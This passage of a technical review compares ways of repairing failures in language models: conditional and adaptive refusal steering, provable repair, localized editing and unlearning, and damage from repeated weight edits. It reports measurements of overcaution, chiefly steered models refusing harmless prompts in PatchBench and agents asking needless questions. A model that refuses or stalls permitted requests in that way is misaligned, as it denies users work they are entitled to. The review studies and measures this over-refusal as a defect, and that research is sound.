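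Conditional activation steering (CAST) measures how closely the model's internal state on a prompt lines up with a second direction, and adds the refusal vector only if the match exceeds a threshold. The developers obtain this second direction by comparing prompts that should trigger the repair with prompts that shouldn't. Harmless prompts below the threshold are unaffected, but a harmless prompt just above it still gets the refusal vector at full strength.

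AdaSteer adapts the steering strength to each prompt. It measures where the prompt's state lies along the refusal direction and along a second direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then uses a rule fitted to example prompts to calculate how far to push in each direction. A jailbreak that has moved the model far from refusing can therefore get a stronger correction than a crude request that the model would nearly have refused anyway.

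AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix that computes the vector to add from the model's hidden state. The developers train the matrix to produce the refusal vector for harmful prompts, and use the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit to keep its output near zero for a sample of harmless ones.

For example, suppose one number in the model's state is 0 for the farewell speech, 1 for an angry complaint to a manager and 2 for an abusive put-down. AST adds the full refusal vector to all three. CAST with a threshold of 1.5 adds it only to the put-down. An AlphaSteer matrix that adds half the vector for each unit of that number adds nothing to the speech, half the vector to the complaint and all of it to the put-down. The complaint is the difficult case. The developers can find out only by testing whether half the vector is enough to make the model refuse it.

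Developers can also intervene on smaller parts of the model while it runs. *NeuronTune* (2025) adjusts the activations of two groups of neurons, one important for safe answers under attack and the other for useful answers to ordinary questions. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, corrects biased outputs at selected attention heads. *AtPatch* (2026) changes how attention is distributed between tokens, but only when a detector flags the input. The paper argues for this selectivity because a neuron in a transformer can behave differently on different inputs, so a fixed edit to it may not work on all of them. This is a fair argument for conditional repairs, but if the detector misses a harmful variant, the model answers without the repair.

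Chu and colleagues compared plain steering with their own weight scaling on three models, using the same refusal direction for both. Under the GCG attack, steering raised the average share of safe replies from 62% to 83%, and scaling raised it to 98%. On Llama 3, steering raised the share only from 81% to 82%. The comparison didn't include any of the conditional or adaptive methods.

Imtiaz and colleagues object that methods of this type often treat the symptoms of an error rather than its cause, and that they add computation to every run. The first objection is weaker because other repairs do not reliably reach the cause either. RepTran and Arachne showed that training or editing weights can also remove a failure without identifying where it came from.

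### Provable repair

All the methods described so far rely on testing to show that a repair worked. *Provable repair* aims for a mathematical guarantee that the repaired network gives acceptable outputs on a stated set of inputs. The set may be a list of individual inputs (*point-wise* repair) or a region containing infinitely many inputs (*region-wise* repair).

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, give an example region from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The network must report no conflict whenever another aircraft is farther away than a safe distance and slower than a certain speed. Testing cannot cover every combination of distance and speed, so a proof is much more useful here than a test suite.

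Earlier provable methods rely on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. If we fix which neurons are on and off, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard solver can look for weight changes that satisfy all the requirements. But the number of on-off patterns grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. For a region with 16 dimensions, the best earlier method needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

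The researchers' tool, ProRepair, calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs across the region, so it doesn't have to list the patterns. If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, it splits the region and repairs the pieces. In one set of tests, it repaired all 36 violations of safety properties, while the best existing method repaired 8.

These guarantees apply to networks much smaller than current language models. Ma, Wang and colleagues report that exact verification can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and that verification with approximate bounds can handle about 100,000. Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, has more than 300,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks alone.

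Point-wise repair is easier to scale because it has to satisfy only a finite list of requirements. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two transformers that classify text, for example by whether a review is positive. The *gap* for each input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. WARP looks for the smallest weight change that makes the gap large enough on every failing input and keeps it large enough on a set of inputs whose classification should be preserved. It changes only the layer just before the final one. To make the problem solvable, it treats the effect of the change as linear. It recalculates and repeats until the requirements hold, then checks them on the real network.

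WARP repaired every failing input and preserved the model's behaviour on every input in the chosen set. On new attacks, it was up to 18.8 percentage points more accurate than methods based on ordinary training. Fine-tuning the whole layer also repaired every failing input but did worst on new ones.

WARP's guarantees are limited in two ways. In some models, the weights WARP would change have too little influence on the output, so it first fine-tunes the last two layers. The guarantee for preserved inputs covers the model's predictions after this step, so it doesn't cover any behaviour lost during fine-tuning. WARP also guarantees that the answer will stay the same if the input moves by less than a certain distance. But Hsu and colleagues measure that distance in the numbers that enter the repaired layer, and nothing limits how far a paraphrase can move those numbers. This means the guarantee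 doesn't cover the reworded prompts that a safety team would worry about.

Running time also grows with the number of possible outputs, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with PRoViT, a provable repair method for image classifiers. The solver-only version of PRoViT failed to finish within 30 minutes for five of nine faults in a dataset with 200 classes. Another version, which fine-tunes briefly before using the solver, repaired slightly more mistakes than RepTran and broke fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer on average.

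It is also unclear what to prove about an abusive chat model. "The reply isn't abusive" is a grader's judgement about a whole text, but the methods need a requirement written as inequalities between output scores. The developers could require the first token of a refusal to outscore every other token on each of the 20 failing prompts, but that wouldn't guarantee that the rest of the reply isn't abusive. The model that Anthropic traced switched from giving instructions to refusing partway through its reply, and a model could presumably also switch from refusing to insulting.

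### Choosing a repair

Every method described here needs access to the model's weights or activations. A company that uses another firm's model over the internet usually has neither. It may be able to fine-tune the model through the provider, but it can rarely choose which neurons to train, so it has to rely on prompts and filters or ask the provider for a fix.

How to change the model also depends on how many failures have been recorded. Imtiaz and colleagues trained on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless texts, while RepTran used a few dozen images. The chat model's developers have 20 failing prompts, which is enough to estimate a steering direction or to rank heads for scaling, but very little for training. Training on so few examples risks overfitting. The version of PRoViT that only fine-tunes, and stops once it has fixed every example, was by far the fastest method, but it broke 20%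 more correct answers than RepTran, which Ishimoto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. If the developers want to train, they should first write many more put-down requests and keep some of them for testing.

Steering is the easiest repair to undo, because the developers can stop adding the vector. They can reverse weight scaling by dividing by the same factor, provided nobody has trained the model since. After any other change to the weights, they need a saved copy of the old values. Being able to undo a repair matters most when the fix is urgent, because the developers will have had little time to look for side effects.

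Changing a model's weights can take little compute. On a single data-centre chip, IRepair with the KL term took 20 to 46 minutes per model, compared with 12 to 22 minutes for DPO. RepTran took about eight minutes on a high-end gaming card. These were small models, but each repair is run only once, whereas steering adds a little computation to every token the model writes, and a separate detector adds more. For a widely used model, a permanent change to the weights may therefore take less compute in the long run. The developers could start with conditional steering, which they can withdraw within minutes, and replace it with a trained repair once they have enough examples to train and test one properly.

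## Whether repairs at the located place work better than repairs elsewhere

Most of these repairs begin by choosing which part of the network to change, on the assumption that it should be the component that explains the failure. That assumption holds only if the component causes the failure, changing it fixes the failure, and changing it does less damage than changing something else.

In the earlier example, ablating one attention head stopped the abuse on 12 of the chat model's 20 failing prompts. This is good evidence that the head helps cause the abuse, but it doesn't show that retraining the head would make the model decline properly. Even if retraining it works, retraining another head might work equally well and change the model's responses to fewer of the benign neighbours. Finding out requires a comparison with repairs elsewhere.

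### Editing facts at other layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the feed-forward layers. They added noise to the prompt, which made the correct answer less probable, and then restored five adjacent layers at a time. A layer's tracing score was the share of the lost probability that restoring those layers recovered. They then edited the model to give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden, and tried the edit separately at nine layers. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should succeed most at layers with high tracing scores.

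Edits with ROME, which rewrites a single feed-forward matrix, were not more successful where tracing scores were higher. The correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. This result is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for the tracing scores to explain.

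The researchers' other experiments are more convincing. They used three more editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to either one layer or five. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly even when the prompt is noisy. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit success, which left tracing scores plenty of room to explain more, but they added at most 3.2%. The link between tracing scores and edit success was clearest for the noisy prompts, where the edit does almost the same thing as causal tracing. For erasing a fact, the goal closest to a safety repair, knowing where the model stored the fact was almost no help.

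Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where the model stores a fact without showing where to edit it.

The experiments used short factual prompts and two models that are now old. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a newer kind of model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, Dream, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was only 0.33. Three localization methods agreed closely with each other in Dream, so random error in the localization is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The match between tracing scores and editing success varied between the paper's two models, so a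 developer can't assume it is always this poor.

### Erasing knowledge from a known place

Causal tracing might still be a bad guide because it points to the wrong layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by planting knowledge in neurons they had chosen. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with questions and answers about invented authors. The models had to forget 10% of the material and keep the rest.

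The researchers first tested three existing localization methods. For each method, they trained only the outgoing weights of the top-ranked 10% of feed-forward neurons to forget. A model that forgets more usually also loses more of everything else, so a comparison at a single point in training can favour either side. The researchers therefore tracked forgetting and retention throughout training and measured the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a model retains more for the same amount of forgetting. On Llama, a random 10% of neurons scored 0.529, and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo, the random neurons scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542.

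For the main experiment, the researchers first trained each model on the material to keep. They then picked a random 10% of the neurons and trained only those on the material to forget, so that they knew where it was. They then tried to erase it by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%. They tested four unlearning procedures on the two models and measured success in two ways, giving 16 comparisons. Changing the same neurons worked better in nine comparisons and worse in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and every p-value was above 0.3.

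Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown up. The study includes a random set of the same size, which Boglioni and colleagues did not include when they tested their oracle in *LACUNA*. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models had forgotten during and after unlearning, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the data back with further training. The right location may matter more for making erasure last.

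Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in added LoRA matrices. A localization score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. The researchers then tried erasing each of 36 facts in both places. Changing the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of them, so only 17 of the 36 facts were easier to erase where they were stored.

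One type of edit won nearly every time, and the facts were split about evenly between the two places, so agreement would have been close to half whatever the reason for the wins. The result of 17 out of 36 therefore doesn't show that location is no better than chance as a guide to the better edit. The experiment does show that accurate localization can lead to choosing the worse intervention. It is weaker evidence about the choice a developer usually faces, which is between two groups of neurons that the same method would edit.

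### Neurons to blame and neurons to patch

In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures in models that write code. Such a model learns software libraries as they were when its training data was collected, so it keeps writing calls that newer versions reject. In the paper's example, a release has removed an option called "loop" from a function, but the model still supplies it. Their repair method, ASTRA, uses a description of the change and one correct solution. The repaired model must then write working code without seeing the description.

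ASTRA first feeds the model the correct solution and compares each correct token's score with that of the highest-scoring alternative. In the example, the model should close the bracket but gives a higher score to a comma, which would introduce another option. If the bracket scores 10 and the comma 12, the bracket's lead is −2, which is 7 short of the 5 that ASTRA requires. ASTRA sets this threshold because a narrower lead might disappear if the prompt were reworded. It checks four wordings of the prompt and counts every token with a lead below 5 as failing.

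It then scores the feed-forward neurons. For each failing token, it calculates

size of (activation × how strongly the outgoing weights favour the correct token over its rival)

and adds up the results, after adjusting for normalisation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation favours the comma over the bracket by 0.2. The neuron's score for this token is 0.6. A neuron that favours the bracket just as strongly also gets 0.6, because a patch can redirect either of them. ASTRA keeps the quarter of the layers with the highest totals, then selects the top neurons in each, with a budget of about 16 neurons per token of the solution.

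The patch changes only these neurons' outgoing weights. The effect on each token's lead is approximately proportional to the change, so every shortfall gives one linear equation. ASTRA finds the smallest change that satisfies all the equations, using a weighting that limits changes to neurons active on unrelated prompts. The solution has a *closed form*, so it can be calculated directly, without training.

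The equations have to be solved together because failing tokens share neurons. Suppose the bracket and a later function name each need 4 more points, and each point added to one takes half a point from the other. Adding 4 to the bracket leaves the function name needing 6, and adding those 6 takes 3 back from the bracket. Adding 8 to each corrects both, because each loses 4 to the other and keeps the 4 it needs. The patch also changes what later layers compute, so ASTRA checks the model again and repeats the calculation, up to ten times.

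The researchers tested ASTRA on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks, starting from the original model each time. On average, the repaired models passed 66.7% of the tasks, compared with 20.1% without repair. The best competing method, Gu and colleagues' earlier gradient-based STAR, reached 48.4%. An ASTRA repair took 2.7 seconds on average.

To measure side effects, they repaired one programming problem at a time and tested the model on 32 others, using BLEU, which measures how closely text matches a reference. The pass rates in the table are averages over the two languages.

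| Model | Passed, unrepaired | Passed, STAR | Passed, ASTRA | BLEU change, STAR | BLEU change, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 7% | 35% | 59% | −1.7% | −4.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 27% | 52% | 76% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| OxCoder-9B | 26% | 58% | 65% | −1.6% | −2.0% |

ASTRA did the most damage to the smallest model, where the patch changed 0.76% to 0.95% of the feed-forward neurons, compared with 0.22% to 0.52% in the larger models. Every repair started from the original weights, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer added dozens of patches to one model.

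The researchers also checked whether the neurons responsible for a failure are the best ones to patch. They calculated a patch that could use every neuron in the selected layers and called the neurons that contributed most to it the *natural carriers*. The overlap between these and the highest-scoring neurons was only 0.15 to 0.20 on average, which means 26 to 33 in common for two sets of 100 neurons. Unrelated sets would overlap by about 0.02, so the score is informative, but the overlap did not exceed 0.29 in any of 1,332 samples.

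The mismatch arises because the score depends on a neuron's current outgoing weights, whose direction the patch changes. A neuron gets a high score if it is active and its outgoing weights already distinguish strongly between the right and wrong tokens. To carry a patch, it only needs to be active on the failing tokens and fairly inactive elsewhere.

But ASTRA patches the high-scoring neurons, not the natural carriers, and still does better than competing methods. Many sets of neurons can satisfy the same equations, as the researchers acknowledge, so a low overlap doesn't mean a repair will fail. The natural carriers come from the researchers' own solver, so they are not an independent record of which neurons are correct.

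The choice of neurons affected the results, but how ASTRA calculated the patch mattered more. With the same type of patch and the same number of neurons, ASTRA's score led to pass rates 11.0 and 8.1 points higher than two gradient-based scores, although the differences on OxCoder-9B were not significant. Correcting the tokens one at a time lowered the pass rate by 34.2 points, and requiring a lead of 1 instead of 5 lowered it by 31.4. The researchers did not test randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of ASTRA's success depends on ranking neurons.

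### When the location helps

One reply to these results is that researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of location. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) distinguishes components that strongly affect the output from those that look up a fact. For example, a model might look up an athlete's sport in its middle layers and turn it into an answer in later ones. Editing the later layers may leave the sport in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still bring it out. Guo, Syed and colleagues therefore edit the lookup layers, which they find partly by training probes to detect where the sport becomes readable. They report a "stark difference" in unlearning and editing depending on the kind of localization used.

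Activation patching can also pick out a component whose own weights do not implement the behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) addresses this by intervening on weights instead, which is closer to what a permanent repair does.

Location can also help when a fault is in one place. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) studies AI agents made of separate modules that an editor can revise. With Qwen as the model, revising the module linked to the failure gave results 2.7 points better than revising a different module chosen at random. The benefit came from agents with a planted rule. A localized revision, combined with a check that discarded bad candidates, improved these agents by 7.7 points, compared with 3.6 for rewriting the whole agent. Agents without the planted rule got slightly worse with every method. With Phi as the model, localization made no significant difference.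 The result fits the idea that location matters most when a fault is concentrated, although these modules are much easier to separate than neurons.

A further reply is to rank components by what a change to them would do. Qian and colleagues' *Intervention Score* starts from the update that an unlearning procedure is about to make. For each group of weights, it uses gradients to predict the effect of making only that group's part of the update:

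score = (predicted forgetting − predicted harm) ÷ size of the predicted effect on neutral text

Predicted harm is the larger of two losses, one on material to keep and one on other protected behaviour, or zero if neither would get worse. A group with predicted forgetting of 0.6, harm of 0.3 and a neutral effect of 0.5 scores 0.6. A group with forgetting of 0.4, harm of 0.1 and a neutral effect of 0.2 scores 1.5, so it ranks higher even though it would cause less forgetting.

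The best groups depend on the procedure. For two closely related unlearning procedures, the sets selected using the score overlapped by only about 0.14. A ranking can also become outdated during the repair, as Chen and colleagues found for circuits during fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues' full method therefore repeats the selection once, late in training.

On questions about invented authors, the full method had a higher average than other ways of selecting weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. Its largest lead over an established localization method was 0.298, but it beat random selection by only 0.005 with one procedure and 0.007 with the other. Random selection also did better than seven of the other nine methods. The researchers combined results from different evaluation runs, so small differences mean little. The comparison is a good argument against ranking weights by blame alone, but it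 does little to show that careful selection beats random selection.

Other results are more favourable to repairs at the located place. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, report better trade-offs than earlier methods when they fine-tune only the parameters they identify as critical. IRepair did better than training every weight, and RepTran repaired far more mistakes than changing the same number of random weights did. RepTran ranks weights partly by how much they influence the output, so its success is consistent with the idea that choosing weights by the effect of changing them works.

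### Cause, repair and damage in five models

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) provides evidence on all three claims for a single failure, in which agents ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent asked to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft, even though there was only one. The researchers tested five models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters in a small simulated workspace.

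The researchers first looked for a cause. In each model, they found a layer where changing the activations along a single direction turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. Random directions had almost no effect, but the researchers tested those with a milder procedure. The located direction removed only 12% to 20% of the questions in four models under that procedure, still clearly more than random directions did.

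They then trained LoRA matrices on corrected examples, either in a band of layers around the located one or in all layers. A repair passed if it at least halved both a simulated supervisor's interventions and the overall burden of supervision, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lost no more than 5 points on a test of general ability. The table shows how many runs passed.

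| Model | Band around the located layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Zavattari and colleagues found a direction that controlled the behaviour in all five models, but the localized repair was reliable in only one. In Gemma, it stopped all the unnecessary questions but also all the legitimate ones. Changing the located layers fixed the target failure but did far more damage than training the whole model. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which models would benefit from a localized repair, and both failed on new models.

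The width of the band seems to be part of the explanation. In gemma, a band of 3 layers was too narrow to learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, the model learned never to ask, and with 18 of its 26 layers, it learned to ask only when a request was unclear. A repair of the abusive chat model could go wrong in the same way if the trained layers have enough capacity to learn to refuse every request about colleagues, but not enough to tell an insult from a farewell speech.

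Even the success in Qwen doesn't prove that the researchers chose the right layers, because they didn't compare the repair with one in an equally wide band elsewhere. The localized repair trained 3.3 million parameters and the full one 15 million, and training fewer parameters might have preserved the model's answers to legitimate questions regardless of which layers they were in.

### Controls for a fair comparison

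As in ablation experiments, the most important control is a set of random components of the same kind and number, preferably from the same layers. Matching the number isn't always enough, because changing components with larger weights makes a stronger edit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) measures how narrowly an edit affects its intended features and divides the result by the same measure for random components. A ratio of 1 means the selected components did no better than random ones.

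For a fair comparison, the random components also need an edit as good as the one made to the located components. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. With a standard steering method, these heads seemed much better places to edit than 16 random heads. When the researchers searched for the best edit to each set, the random heads were often just as effective. The apparent advantage arose largely because the standard method's edit was far from the best one.

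Researchers should compare side effects at the same level of success, as Lee and colleagues did by tracing the whole trade-off between the two. Otherwise a weak edit can look precise because it changes little. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four localization methods, which either failed to beat untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results. It could not separate the effect of location from the effect of the edit, partly because the edits were not fully matched for damage.

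An alternative that ignores location is also worth including in the comparison. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) tested models repairing ordinary programs, and compared edits at the suspected fault with equally large edits at an unrelated place and with starting again. Edits at the suspected fault did slightly better than the unrelated ones in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For Mistral-Small-24B, 0.6% of the localized attempts succeeded, compared with 11.9% of the fresh ones. Difficulty inserting edits may explain some of that gap, because about a fifth of this model's patched programs were not valid code.

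The developers of the abusive chat model could run a similar test before trusting their ranking. They would train the neurons selected by the ranking in one copy of the model, and a different random set of neurons in each of 19 other copies. The random sets would be the same size as the selected set and come from the same layers. Each copy would get the same training examples and its own tuned learning rate, and its training would stop once it passed an agreed share of new put-down requests. The developers would then count how many benign neighbours each copy refuses, and record any set that never reaches the agreed share as a failure. If the ranking were no better than chance, the selected neurons would have a one in 20 chance of beating all 19 random sets.

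## How often a repair breaks other behaviour

How often a repair is found to break other behaviour depends on the repair, the model and, most of all, the test. One repair to an 8-billion-parameter chat model lowered its MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but made it refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Developers who ran only MMLU would have missed this side effect.

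### Steering and benign neighbours

Both figures come from PatchBench, which Canesse and colleagues built to provide specific failures for repairs to fix. They ranked each of the eight models' unsafe answers by having another language model compare pairs and pick the more harmful answer. They then read the top 200 answers for each model and kept 50. Of the resulting 400 failures, 38.5% concern weapons, 36% computer attacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

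Each failure has the 29 neighbours described earlier, of which 19 are harmful and ten are benign. Each repair gets two scores, and a perfect repair would get 100 on both. The first is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the repaired model refuses. The second is the percentage of the ten benign neighbours that it does not refuse.

The researchers tested four steering methods on four models, with 50 failures per model. AST adds the refusal vector to every prompt, CAST adds it only above a threshold, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust it for each prompt. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of benign neighbours not refused.

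| Model | No steering | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

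The repair in the opening example is CAST on Llama 8B. Before steering, the model refused about six of the 20 harmful prompts in a typical set, so rewording a prompt sometimes made it refuse. With CAST it refused about 16, but the number of benign neighbours it answered fell from nearly all ten to about seven. Its MMLU score fell from 68.28% to 68.21%.

The next table gives the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, for all the repairs.

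| Model | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −20.81 | −3.44 | −2.50 | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.62 | −1.16 | −11.85 | −10.29 |
| Llama 8B | −6.20 | −0.07 | −5.81 | −2.50 |
| Gemma 4B | −17.20 | −0.52 | −4.00 | −10.20 |

The two tests favour different methods. CAST lowers MMLU scores least, by an average of 1.3 points compared with 7.0 for AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer does best on the benign neighbours, leaving an average of 89.7% unrefused compared with 80.3% for CAST, and it also refuses more of the harmful prompts. The results probably differ because CAST rarely adds its vector to exam questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks, but adds it more often to benign neighbours, which do look like jailbreaks.

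The neighbour score also misses some damage, because it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a wrong or incoherent one. With AdaSteer, Mistral's score fell by only 3.2 points on the benign neighbours but by 11.85 on MMLU, so AdaSteer evidently made some answers worse without turning them into refusals.

In these results, models refuse harmless prompts either because they contain alarming words (*lexical* over-refusal) or because they have the same form as the harmful request (*structural* over-refusal). If the developers of the abusive chat model steer it to refuse requests for put-downs, it might also refuse to explain how to respond to an insult (lexical) or to write a message congratulating a named colleague (structural). AlphaSteer on Llama 8B mostly showed structural over-refusal. CAST leaned towards structural over-refusal on Llama and lexical over-refusal on Gemma,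 so developers need to test for both even when they use a method already tested on another model.

The training data may be part of the cause. The researchers taught CAST when to add the vector by contrasting harmful prompts with everyday instructions from a public dataset. As with neuron rankings, a direction learned that way can reflect anything that distinguishes the two groups, including the form of the request. Training on harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones might reduce the problem, though the researchers didn't test this.

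Errors by the grader, WildGuard, make over-refusal look slightly milder than it is. Three people labelled 202 replies, and the majority view was that 78 were refusals. WildGuard identified 67 of those and wrongly marked four of the other 124 replies as refusals. Canesse and colleagues argue that this bias affects all the methods alike and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if WildGuard errs at the same rates on benign neighbours, CAST's measured loss of 26 points on Llama corresponds to a real loss of about 32.

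The scores also depend on the choice of neighbours. The language model Mistral Large wrote the ones used in the table. When GPT-4o wrote them instead, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but CAST's score on Llama's benign neighbours fell from 70.8 to 60.6, even though the repair had not changed.

The rates also vary from one model to another. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AST, by far the most damaging method on the small models, left 94.5% of the benign neighbours unrefused on Scout, while AlphaSteer left only 74.8%. AST also stopped fewer harmful prompts on Scout than on any of the small models, so its steering may have been weaker.

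These results don't measure how many ordinary users would meet a needless refusal, because benign neighbours are hard cases by design and most real requests look much less like jailbreaks. The repairs were also broader than a fix for one failure, since the researchers fitted each method once per model, using up to 1,500 harmful prompts, and applied the result to all 50 failures. A repair for put-down requests alone might do less damage, or it might be cruder and do more, because it would be fitted on only 20 failing prompts.

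### Damage from repeated edits

Unlike steering, an edit to the weights stays in the model, and the next edit builds on it. Most of the evidence on how edits accumulate comes from studies that edit facts in a model. Researchers usually check that the model gives the new answer, that it still does so when the question is reworded, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, a property they call *locality*.

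Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, added eight general tasks to those checks, including arithmetic, summarising and dialogue. They edited GPT-2 XL and two early Llama models with four methods, and scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with one method, KN, reduced the first Llama model's scores to nearly zero on every task.

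"Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models: Regularization to the Rescue" attributes the loss of general abilities to the size of the weight changes. When ROME was used on GPT-2 XL, one edit changed 20% of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, the figure was 73%. The paper's remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. RECT preserved more than 94% of the editing performance, but the paper leaves open whether it would hold up over longer series of edits.

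A model's general ability doesn't hold up indefinitely under repeated edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested RECT, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and another method over 20,877 edits, and general ability typically fell to near zero within 4,000. In *HiEdit* (2026), the older methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000.

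The decline can also be sudden. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that general ability stayed stable through the early rounds of editing and collapsed soon after the tenth. A clean result after the first few repairs is therefore weak evidence that the next few will be harmless.

Liu and colleagues attribute the accumulating damage to how far the weights can drift. The same methods hold up far better when they make all the edits at once, and this *batch editing* still worked after 10,000 edits. MEMIT calculates each new edit as if there had been no others, so in the worst case the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes earlier edits into account, which slows the growth to a logarithmic rate. With batch editing, the total change stays below a fixed limit.

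In a simplified case with a single weight, suppose the model's existing knowledge resists change with a strength of 9, and each edit pulls the weight in the same direction with a strength of 1, aiming for a shift of 1. A method that ignores earlier edits moves the weight by 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, every time. If the method adds each past edit to the resistance, later steps shrink to 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Solving for 100 edits together gives a single change of 100 ÷ (100 + 9), or about 0.92.

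| Number of edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Counting earlier edits as resistance | Solving for all edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.7 | 0.99 |

Real edits differ in direction and partly cancel, so these are worst cases. Liu and colleagues also derive a way to add edits one at a time and get the same result as a batch. The method keeps a running total of the inputs from past edits and readjusts those edits whenever it adds a new one, although small rounding errors can accumulate. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the original weights and recalculating all their repairs together, instead of stacking each one on the last. This may not prevent the damage entirely, since Gu, Xu and colleagues found that larger batches usually did more harm too.

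A safety team is unlikely to make thousands of edits, and it usually wants to suppress an output rather than replace a fact. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, by Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), is the closest match to this situation. They stopped OLMo-7B from reciting passages of its training text by changing the outgoing weights of a few neurons, with at most five such changes per passage.

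One repair changed general test scores by less than 0.4 points, but it broke 19.3% of the original model's correct predictions of the suppressed words in other contexts. For example, a model edited to stop completing a memorised sentence with "Tuesday" may also fail to write "Tuesday" where it belongs. A competing method, REVS, broke only 4.1% of these predictions but left more of the memorised passages recoverable.

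They also applied 100 repairs to the same model without resetting it. After 50 repairs, average scores on general tasks had fallen by at most 2.2 points. After 100, they had fallen by 14.8 points on a sentence-completion test and 15.3 on factual questions. Perplexity on ordinary text started at 16.6 and rose by between 1.5 and 107.7 when the same 100 repairs were applied in three different orders, so developers who test only one order could easily miss much of the damage.

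### Damage that standard editing tests miss

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests an ability that the usual checks leave out. A chatbot with a search tool has to choose whether to rely on its memory or on the documents it retrieves. Anand edited 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, then asked about unedited facts while supplying one correct document, one outdated one and one written to mislead.

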